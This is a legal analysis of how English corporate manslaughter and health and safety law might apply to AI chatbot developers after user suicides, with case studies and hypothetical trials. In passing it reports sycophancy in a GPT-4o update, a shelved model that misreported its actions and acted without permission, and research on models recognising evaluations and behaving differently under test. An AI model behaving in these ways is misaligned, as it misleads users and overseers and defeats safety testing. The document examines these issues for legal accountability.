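The jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter, although there was evidence for all three purposes. Alice Figueiredo was 22 when she took her own life on a psychiatric ward at Goodmayes Hospital on 7 July 2015. She had been a patient there since February. Between 15 February and 9 June, her notes recorded 18 incidents in which she tried to harm herself with the same kind of everyday item. In at least half of them, she had taken the item from a communal toilet.

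The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) list the ways the Trust knew about this, including three formal incident reports, her detailed patient notes, her doctor's concerns and letters from her parents. The Trust started a review of how it managed these items the day after the first incident. The review did not even cover whether patients had harmed themselves with them, and within a month there was no further word of it.

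Precautions were also available. Since the ward opened in 2011, the Trust had kept the item out of patients' own bathrooms, and the judge could see no reason for this except the danger of self-harm. Staff could have locked the communal toilet while she was acutely ill with little more than inconvenience, since every patient had a private toilet. For most of her stay, her care plan barred her from using the communal toilet, but staff repeatedly failed to enforce this.

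The Metropolitan Police's *Alice Figueiredo death* says that staff formally reported only 13 of a possible 81 incidents of self-harm. The judge still found that the Trust had actual knowledge of the problem, because its other records contained the information. An AI company could likewise know about a danger that never reached its official risk register, if testers had described it in emails and bug reports.

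The judge accepted that in 2015 the NHS had no national policy on keeping the item off mental health wards. The judge applied "reasonable and not optimal standards of care" and refused to hold the Trust to a higher standard than other trusts. But the main criticism was that the Trust had failed to deal with a serious problem on one of its own wards, and it did not need a national policy to see the problem.

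### What the verdicts reveal

The jury deliberated for 24 days, the joint-longest time in English legal history, according to New Law Journal's *Tragedy could have been avoided*. In June 2025 it convicted the Trust only of the health and safety offence, under section 3 of the 1974 Act. It cleared the ward manager, Benjamin Aninakwa, of gross negligence manslaughter but convicted him of failing to take reasonable care for the safety of others. The judge fined the Trust £565,000 and gave Aninakwa a six-month suspended prison sentence.

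The acquittals show only that jurors were not sure of everything the prosecution had to prove for manslaughter. Several explanations fit the evidence:

- **Causation.** The pathologist agreed that he could not rule out a realistic possibility that she would have died without the item. Both defendants relied on this when they asked the judge to stop the manslaughter case, but the judge let it continue.
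- **Timing.** Her condition had improved by June. The judge accepted that by the day she died the Trust no longer needed to restrict her access to the item, so jurors may have thought that the worst failings were over.
- **Grossness.** Jurors may have thought that the failings were serious, but not bad enough for manslaughter.
- **Senior management.** They may have doubted that senior managers played a substantial part. This could explain the Trust's acquittal but not Aninakwa's, because the individual offence has no such element.

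The defence argued that causation was the reason. The judge called this "a matter of conjecture" and, at sentencing, was also not sure that the item had played more than a minimal part in the death.

The health and safety conviction is more informative. Jurors must have been sure that the Trust exposed patients to a real risk, and the Trust must have failed to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. But the conviction does not show how far short jurors thought the Trust had fallen, so a chatbot company could not cite the case as authority that 18 warnings are too few for a gross breach. Nor could a prosecutor claim that the Trust avoided a manslaughter conviction only because the cause of death was disputed.

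### Testers' concerns before the GPT-4o update

Warnings about an AI model can be much vaguer than those at Goodmayes. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

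Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-release test for it. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

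The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This would be fairly weak evidence that OpenAI had foreseen a danger to life, because the testers were uneasy about the model without identifying what was wrong. There is stronger evidence that precautions were available, since OpenAI could have delayed the update while it investigated the testers' concerns, and it reversed the change within days. There is little sign that it tolerated a known danger, because its test results before the release conflicted and it acted quickly once the problem became clear. The company in the example case, by contrast, had a precise result and a known fix.

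OpenAI published its account on 2 May 2025 and promised to block future launches based on testers' judgments, even when the measurements looked good. Another developer that dismissed similar unease among its testers a year later could not claim that nobody had realised it might matter.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update, so the update played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require carelessness.

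The parents allege that OpenAI had technology to block certain conversations and used it to protect copyrighted material, but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm. They also allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o before a rival product. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed their son to seek help more than 100 times.

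A British prosecutor who proved similar facts could use the blocking technology to show that a precaution was available, and the flagged messages to show that the company's systems had detected the danger. Jurors would still need to hear whether ending a conversation protects a suicidal person or leaves them more isolated. The flags would be stronger evidence of tolerance if someone at the company had seen them, or if managers had decided that nobody needed to look.

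On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards so they would stay reliable in long conversations. This is good evidence of what OpenAI knew in August 2025, but the Raines need earlier documents to prove what it knew in April.

No court is reported to have decided whether the Raines' allegations are true. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered their lawsuit coordinated with others against OpenAI, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December, and that the two sides were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product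 liability law. The distinction matters less for corporate manslaughter, because the 2007 Act covers the duties of suppliers of both goods and services.

### From failures to deaths

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was over a million people a week (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025). At the same rate, the example company would have 3,000 such users a week, more than the 2,000 the example assumes.

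As before, each of them has one conversation a week. If a share *s* of those conversations are long, the failure rates of 1% and 12% give:

weekly failures = 2,000 × [0.01 × (1 − *s*) + 0.12 × *s*] = 20 + 220*s*

If half the conversations are long, the 1,000 short ones produce 10 failures and the 1,000 long ones produce 120. That is 130 a week, or 390 over the three weeks the company saved. The earlier figure of 75 a week was based on only a quarter being long.

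These failures are bad replies, not deaths. A user may ignore the reply, change their mind or get help from someone else, and some users would die whatever the chatbot wrote. Nobody knows how often a bad reply changes the outcome. The table uses invented rates to show how much the risk of death depends on this, and it treats each failure as a separate chance of a death.

| One bad reply in how many causes a death? | Expected deaths from 390 failures | Chance of at least one death |
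|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

The number of failures is uncertain too. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary use. Its system for finding conversations about suicide also flags some harmless ones, and the clinicians who rated replies about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If the example company's tests were similarly difficult, the real failure rate in long conversations might be 3%, or 40 failures a week instead of 130.

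Jurors would not have to decide which row of the table is right, because the company did not know either when it released the chatbot, and it had an easy way to reduce the danger. Even a 4% chance of causing someone's death is a large risk to take for a three-week head start. The company would have a much better argument if it had good evidence that only one bad reply in ten million would lead to a death.

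### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. Zeff (2026) writes in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors but worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

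A prosecutor could use OpenAI's decision to answer the claim that no AI company can realistically delay a launch. The industry was moving quickly at the time, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had released several new models that month. OpenAI still gave up a finished product, whereas the example company refused to wait three weeks.

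The defence could fairly object that the two cases involve different dangers, and that one decision does not establish an industry practice. Zeff describes such a cancellation as rare. OpenAI had other recent models to offer its customers, while a start-up might have only one product. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed to meet OpenAI's own standard, not a legal one, so the decision does not show what failure rate the law would accept in conversations about suicide.

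### Hindsight

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this affects judgments of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Giving another group an instruction meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

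The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a corporate manslaughter trial, because its participants were deciding a civil claim, while a criminal jury has to be sure that the conduct fell far below the standard. But a difference of 33 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, particularly as a judge's warning may not remove it.

Dated test results reduce this problem, but they can mislead jurors who see only some of them. A large developer might record 300 concerns before a launch, of which 299 come to nothing. If jurors see only the one that preceded a death, it will look like an unmistakable warning. The defence should be able to show them the other 299 and explain how the company decided which ones to pursue. This evidence would help a company that had missed one ambiguous report more than it would help a company that had measured the danger.

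Safeguards that came later can mislead jurors in the same way. OpenAI has since worked on safety summaries, which help ChatGPT to recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. A jury judging a release from early 2025 should not assume that a careful developer would have had them at the time. Baron Bramwell warned against this kind of reasoning in *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869), saying that a company does not provide evidence against itself merely by adopting a new precaution after an accident.

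### Whether this discourages testing

Avoiding tests so that prosecutors have no results to use would be a poor strategy for a company. By 2025 developers had public warnings about chatbots and suicide, so failing to test for the danger could itself be a gross breach. The judge in the Figueiredo case took a similar view when Aninakwa claimed not to have known about many of the incidents. The judge disbelieved him, but added that such ignorance would have been "seriously negligent" in a ward manager.

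A company is also much safer legally if it acts on what it finds. Suppose one developer discovers a 12% failure rate and reduces it to 1% before release, while another releases a product with a 12% failure rate without testing it. The second has no damaging test result, but unlike the first, it has no record of taking care, and an expert may be able to measure the failure rate after a death.

The more realistic danger is that companies will keep testing but write less down. A nervous lawyer might tell testers not to record that a model "felt" slightly off, yet OpenAI came to regard such remarks as important. Companies might also stop publishing frank accounts of their mistakes. Prosecutors could lessen these effects by focusing on clear findings that a company ignored, and by treating a record of honest disagreement as a sign that people took safety seriously.

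### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. In the example case, the true failure rate in long conversations might then be above 12%. The difficulty of the test conversations has the opposite effect, making the model look less safe than it is, and jurors could not know which effect was larger without data from real use.

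The problem would matter more if the chatbot had passed its tests, because the company could then argue that it had tested properly and that the model's behaviour had misled it. That defence would be good if nobody at the company had reason to suspect the model's test behaviour, but weak if its own researchers had warned that the model recognised tests. A careful company could check by releasing the model to a small share of users first and comparing their conversations with the test results. OpenAI's October 2025 figures came partly from real conversations, so such a comparison is practicable for a large developer. However, the developer has to protect users' privacy, and some users may encounter the fault before it is corrected.

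### Legal privilege

A company might try to keep its findings from the jury by claiming legal privilege, which lets it withhold certain confidential communications connected with legal advice or litigation. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered how far this privilege covers internal investigations. ENRC, a mining company, had hired lawyers and forensic accountants after a whistleblower alleged corruption. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, later demanded the lawyers' interview notes and the accountants' work.

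The High Court ordered ENRC to hand over most of the documents, but the Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege protected the interview notes and the accountants' work. ENRC reasonably expected a prosecution when it created them, and it did so mainly to avoid one or defend itself.

Ordinary red-teaming would rarely meet those conditions, because developers test a chatbot before release to find out whether it works safely, usually with no particular legal case in mind. Sending the results to a lawyer would not make them privileged. If the company hired lawyers after a user's death to prepare for a possible prosecution, their interviews with engineers might be protected, but the original test results would not.

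Legal advice privilege is a separate protection that applies even when no litigation is expected. It covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice. In *ENRC* the Court of Appeal considered itself bound by an earlier decision that only employees authorised to seek and receive legal advice count as the client. An engineer's email to the company's lawyer about dangerous replies might therefore not be privileged, but a lawyer's advice to the board about the legal risk of releasing the chatbot normally would be.

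Jurors in the example case could therefore see the 12% result and the engineers' estimate of a three-week delay, but not the lawyers' advice. They could not treat the company's claim to privilege as a sign of guilt. If managers had released the chatbot because a lawyer told them it was lawful, the company could disclose that advice, but it might then have to disclose other advice on the same subject.

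## How the evidence reaches a jury, and three versions of one case

A prosecutor and then a judge would look at the company's test results before any jury decided whether its breach was gross, and either could end the case. Expert witnesses would have to explain the results, and most people who know how AI companies test chatbots have worked for one of those companies.

### The decision to charge

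The CPS explains that prosecutors, not the police, decide whether to charge in serious or complex cases. Kingsley Napley (2025) summarises the test as whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A realistic prospect means conviction is more likely than not. Section 17 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* also requires the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, to consent to the prosecution, but any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent.

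The public interest is rarely an obstacle, because the CPS regards corporate manslaughter as inherently serious and will usually charge it if the evidence is strong enough. Predicting what a jury would think of the company's conduct is harder, because there are no earlier verdicts about chatbots for a prosecutor to look at, as there are about unsupported trenches.

The CPS is more likely to charge a company when the failing extends throughout its management. If one person is responsible for nearly everything a very small company does, prosecutors may charge that person with gross negligence manslaughter and the company only with a health and safety offence. The founder of a three-person chatbot start-up could therefore face prison while a large developer faced a fine for similar conduct.

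Prosecutors often add a health and safety charge to the manslaughter charge. This can protect the defendant, because jurors who think a company behaved badly might otherwise convict it of manslaughter to make sure it is punished. In a chatbot case, that protection depends on whether section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies.

### Who can give expert evidence on AI safety

The CPS expects expert evidence to be critical in many cases to deciding whether a breach was gross. That evidence may cover the activity that led to the death and the company's general management of safety. In the example case, someone who tests language models could explain the 12% result, and a clinician could explain how suicidal people may react to a chatbot's replies. A safety consultant from another industry could assess how managers dealt with the warning, even without AI experience.

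Courts admit expert opinion only on matters that jurors are unlikely to understand without help. Padley (2023), in *A Practical Guide to the Use of Expert Evidence in Criminal Cases*, adds that the opinion must belong to a body of knowledge or experience organised or recognised well enough to be reliable. In *R v Dlugosz*, the Court of Appeal required the opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Padley doubts that criminal courts would accept one person's untested views.

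The defence might argue that AI safety is too new to meet these tests, and quote NIST, which describes the science of measuring it as immature. That objection would be strong against a witness who claimed to know how many deaths a 12% failure rate causes, but weak against one who described how the company did its testing and what could have reduced the failures, because another expert could check the witness's work.

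The Criminal Practice Directions 2023 set out factors for judges to consider when they assess the reliability of an expert's opinion. These include the quality of the data, the validity of the method, the margin of uncertainty, whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and where the opinion sits in the range of expert views. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Crown Court* lists the directions with the current procedure rules.

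The margin of uncertainty could matter a lot in the example case. If the 12% figure came from 12 failures in 100 conversations, the true rate for that kind of conversation could plausibly be between about 7% and 20%. If it came from 120 failures in 1,000, the range would be about 10% to 14%. An expert would also have to explain who decided which replies were bad and how often the raters agreed.

Independence is a bigger problem than reliability. The defendant's engineers can testify about what they did and saw, but jurors would have reason to distrust their opinion that their employer acted reasonably. A rival's engineer might want the defendant convicted, or might defend a bad practice because their own company follows it. The defendant's former employees may own shares in it or have signed confidentiality agreements.

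These connections do not automatically exclude a witness. Under *Part 19 Expert Evidence* of the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert's opinion must be objective and unbiased, and the duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. Experts must also disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality, so jurors would learn that a witness owned shares in a competitor.

University researchers, clinicians who have studied chatbots, and staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would be more independent. But few of them have attended the meetings where companies decide whether to release a model. The prosecution might therefore need one industry witness to describe normal practice and independent experts to say whether that practice was any good.

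Each expert would have to keep to their own subject. In *R v Pabon* (2018), a former Barclays trader appealed after being convicted over the rigging of an interest rate benchmark. The prosecution's banking expert had strayed beyond his expertise and asked other people for help while he was still giving evidence. The Court of Appeal criticised the expert severely but upheld the conviction as safe. In a chatbot trial, an engineer might be tempted to stray in the same way if a lawyer asked whether one bad reply could lead someone to suicide.

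### How a judge can stop the case

Once the prosecution has presented its evidence, the defence can submit that there is no case to answer. Under *R v Galbraith* (1981), the judge must stop the case if there is no evidence of the offence, or if the evidence, taken at its highest, is too weak for a properly directed jury to convict on it. If the strength of the evidence depends on whether a witness is reliable, the judge should normally leave the case to the jury.

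Mr Justice Coulson applied this test in *R v Cornish and Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust* (2016) at the Inner London Crown Court. Frances Cappuccini died in October 2012, hours after giving birth by caesarean section. She had needed a further operation under general anaesthetic. After it, Nadeem Azeez, an anaesthetist, removed her breathing tube, but she did not breathe properly, so he ventilated her with a bag and mask. Errol Cornish, a locum consultant, helped him for no more than 40 minutes. Azeez later left the country, and the CPS prosecuted Cornish and the Trust.

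The prosecution said Cornish should have put the tube back immediately. But the only written guidance in evidence came from the Trust, and it recommended a bag and mask. Coulson had expected the prosecution to produce guidance on how long doctors could safely continue with that method, but it produced none. The prosecution's expert, Professor Hopkins, called the failure to replace the tube basic and fundamental. Under cross-examination, he accepted that it could be reasonable to call another consultant instead, which was essentially what Cornish had done.

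The prosecution accused the Trust of appointing unsuitable doctors, failing to appraise Azeez properly, and leaving it unclear who was supervising him that day. Coulson found no evidence to support the first two allegations. Hopkins could not say whether Azeez was underqualified, because he did not know what Azeez's earlier work in Pakistan had involved. There was evidence of a breach in the supervision arrangements, but nothing to show that it was gross. Three more senior anaesthetists had come to help, and nobody had shown that the confusion delayed them.

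A prosecution of an AI company could fail in the same way if its expert asserted, without giving reasons, that a careful developer would have waited. The expert would also badly damage the case by conceding that a reasonable company might have released the chatbot with a helpline message. The example case includes a clear warning, which was missing in *Cornish*. Coulson noted that no alarms had sounded while Cornish was in the room and that the patient's oxygen levels had been good.

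The company could also argue that the release was a single error of judgment. Coulson thought a mistake in appointing one doctor would be a one-off failure, not a deficiency in how the Trust managed its activities. A decision to release a product to 2 million people is different, because it is a central part of how senior managers run the business. The prosecution would still have a stronger case if it showed that managers had also ignored test results before earlier launches.

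In *Cornish*, the CPS had assumed that it could convict the Trust only by proving that one of the doctors was guilty of manslaughter. The Trust's solicitors wrote in *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies* (Local Government Lawyer) that they never understood this assumption. Coulson pointed out that a trust could be guilty under the 2007 Act even if neither doctor was. Prosecutors of an AI company therefore do not have to prove that any one engineer or manager was grossly negligent.

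### What jurors need to know about grossness

If the judge lets the case continue, jurors need to know how bad the defendant's conduct has to be for them to convict. In *R v Sellu* (2016), the Court of Appeal quashed a surgeon's conviction partly because the trial judge had not explained this properly.

David Sellu treated James Hughes, who developed a perforated bowel after a knee replacement and died in February 2010. The prosecution said Sellu had failed to recognise how ill Hughes was and to act on it. In 2013 a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter by ten votes to two, and he served 15 months in prison.

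According to The Justice Gap's *Poor, bad and truly atrocious*, the trial judge asked jurors only whether Sellu fell below the expected standard "in a way that was gross or severe". During the appeal hearing, one judge remarked that "gross" means something quite different to a young person today. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge's direction was not enough. Judges don't have to use set wording, but jurors must be able to tell a serious or even very serious mistake from conduct that is truly exceptionally bad.

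Experts at Sellu's trial also told the jury whether they thought he was grossly negligent. The judge repeated their opinions in his summing up without telling jurors how to treat them, and jurors may simply have adopted them. Harwood (2017) therefore concludes in *Drawing the line* that judges must direct juries carefully about such opinions.

The law sometimes allows experts to comment on the question the jury has to decide. *Evidence of Opinion*, a textbook chapter, describes *R v Stockwell*, in which a facial mapping expert testified that the defendant was the robber in a set of photographs. The Court of Appeal allowed this as long as the judge told jurors that they did not have to agree with the expert. Jurors cannot compare facial measurements as an expert can, but deciding whether conduct was gross is specifically their job.

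The CPS therefore wants experts to give jurors examples and yardsticks. In the example case, an expert could testify that the chatbot failed twelve times as often in long conversations as in short ones, that three weeks' work would have closed the gap, and that restarting long conversations would have reduced the danger in the meantime. The expert should not call the release grossly negligent.

*Sellu* concerned an individual, and the 2007 Act has its own definition of a gross breach. But in *Cornish*, Coulson held that "gross" must have the same grave meaning as in the common law, because the Act did not define the word. That reasoning is odd, since he had just quoted the definition in section 1(4)(b). His conclusion is easier to defend, because the government intended the Act to keep the common law threshold. The CPS reports that judges often use the common law language in corporate cases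 despite the statutory definition.

The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026) gives judges sample directions. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance quotes a passage from the Compendium that calls for "a clear warning as to the high threshold". In a corporate case, the most sensible direction would start with the words of section 1(4)(b) and use the passage from *Sellu* to explain how far "far below" is. Jurors would then understand the threshold without having to ask whether the conduct was criminal.

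Judges often put their directions in writing. According to the Court of Appeal, the judge at Hongchi Xiao's trial gave the jury legal directions at the start and again just before the lawyers' closing speeches. When jurors asked in a note about the waiver the victim had signed, the judge discussed the question with the lawyers and added a written answer.

Judges may also give jurors a route to verdict, which is a list of questions to answer in order. In the example case the judge would already have decided that the company owed the user a duty of care, so the list might be:

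1. Are you sure that the company failed to take reasonable care when it released the chatbot?
2. Are you sure that the way senior management ran or organised the company's activities was a substantial element in that failure?
3. Are you sure that the company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it, so that it was truly exceptionally bad and not just a serious or very serious mistake?
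4. Are you sure that this gross breach made more than a minimal contribution to the user's death?

If the answer to any question is no, the verdict is not guilty. The judge would explain the section 8 factors alongside the third question.

Jurors may disagree about which failing was gross. Suppose six blame the release date and the other six blame the lack of a limit on conversation length. Sellu's lawyers argued that the jury needed to agree on one particular failing, but the Court of Appeal held that this was unnecessary on the facts of his case. A judge in a chatbot trial would have to decide whether the alleged failings were parts of one bad decision or separate accusations.

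### Three versions of the example case

Small changes to the facts could lead to a different verdict. The table sets out three versions of the example case. In each, as before, the prosecution has proved everything except grossness, and a quarter of the conversations are long.

| | The company found nothing | The company released a partial fix | The company overruled its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
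| Tests of long conversations | No bad replies in 200 conversations of 40 messages each | 12% failure rate | 12% failure rate |
| What it did next | Released on schedule, after the same tests as its competitors | Added a filter, then released on schedule | Released on schedule with no fix, against its safety team's advice and its published framework |
| Real failure rate in long conversations | 12%, which investigators discovered after the death by testing conversations of 200 messages | 4% | 12% |
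| Bad replies a week | 75 | 35 | 75 |

The chatbot is equally dangerous in the first and last versions, but the companies are not equally to blame.

#### The company that found nothing

The defence would say that the company looked for the danger, found no sign of it and did as much as its competitors. The number of tests was reasonable. If the chatbot had failed in 12% of 40-message conversations, a test of 200 such conversations would almost certainly have found at least one failure. A test of only 20 would have had about an 8% chance of finding none.

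Prosecutors would criticise the length of the test conversations. People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, and a test that stops after 40 messages cannot detect a fault that appears after 150. Showing that it matched its competitors would not help the company much if none of them tested longer conversations either.

The outcome of this case could depend on the release date. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its own safeguards in August 2025. A company that released its chatbot before then had much less reason to look for the problem, and prosecutors would probably not charge it. If they did, the judge might well stop the trial, as Coulson did in *Cornish*.

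By 2026 a failure to test longer conversations would be hard to excuse, but it might still be an ordinary mistake. It could be more serious if the company's own records showed that suicidal users often exchanged hundreds of messages with the chatbot. Jurors could then reasonably disagree about whether testing conversations of only 40 messages was careless or exceptionally bad.

#### The company that released a partial fix

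The filter reduced the bad replies from 75 to 35 a week, but waiting three weeks would have reduced them to 20. The company could therefore have prevented another 15 a week, or 45 over the three weeks. Prosecutors would stress that managers knew this and chose to expose suicidal users to those replies to launch earlier.

The company would reply that the filter removed nearly three-quarters of the avoidable failures, and that it had weighed a real danger, taken a substantial precaution and at worst stopped too soon. Its lawyers would call that an error of judgment, which under *Misra* is not enough for manslaughter.

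Jurors would need to know whether the company had tested the filter before relying on it. If engineers had measured the 4% rate, managers at least understood what risk they were taking. If managers had only hoped that the filter would work, its later success would be little evidence that they had been careful. Finishing the full fix three weeks after the launch would support the company's claim that it took the danger seriously, whereas moving the engineers to another product would suggest that the filter was an excuse to launch.

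Reasonable juries could differ most over this version. Some jurors would see a company that dealt with most of a difficult problem, while others would ask why it did not also restart long conversations until the full fix was ready. If the company had tested the filter and kept working on the problem, an acquittal of manslaughter seems more likely. A health and safety conviction would be easier to obtain if section 3 applies, because the burden of proof is reversed.

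#### The company that overruled its staff

The CPS regards several of the facts here as relevant to a gross breach, including a failure to follow the organisation's own written procedures. In cases against individuals, it also tells prosecutors to look for people who ignored colleagues' warnings of serious danger. In *Misra*, one of the doctors' faults was ignoring advice from others in the medical team. In a corporate case that Kingsley Napley (2026) describes, the judge found that the employer had "simply ignored" repeated warnings before two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed.

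The company's best reply is that managers are entitled to overrule their staff. Safety teams exist to raise objections, and if this one had opposed the last ten launches and no harm had followed, its eleventh objection might not have seemed decisive. The broken promise would matter less if the framework covered cyberattacks rather than suicidal users.

Jurors would want to see how managers reached the decision. A memo showing that the new chatbot was replacing a more dangerous one could lead to an acquittal, even if the managers had compared the two badly. If the only recorded reason was that the company could not miss its launch date, a conviction would be likely, because the managers knew about the danger, they could have removed it in three weeks, and their own specialists had told them to wait.

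Removing these facts one at a time shows how much each matters. Without the published framework, the prosecution's case would be only slightly weaker. Without the safety team's advice, managers could more plausibly say they had not understood the test results. Without the 12% result, the company would be in much the same position as the one that found nothing. If the fix had needed a year instead of three weeks, reasonable jurors could disagree about the decision to release, though they would still want to know why the company had not kept the conversations short.
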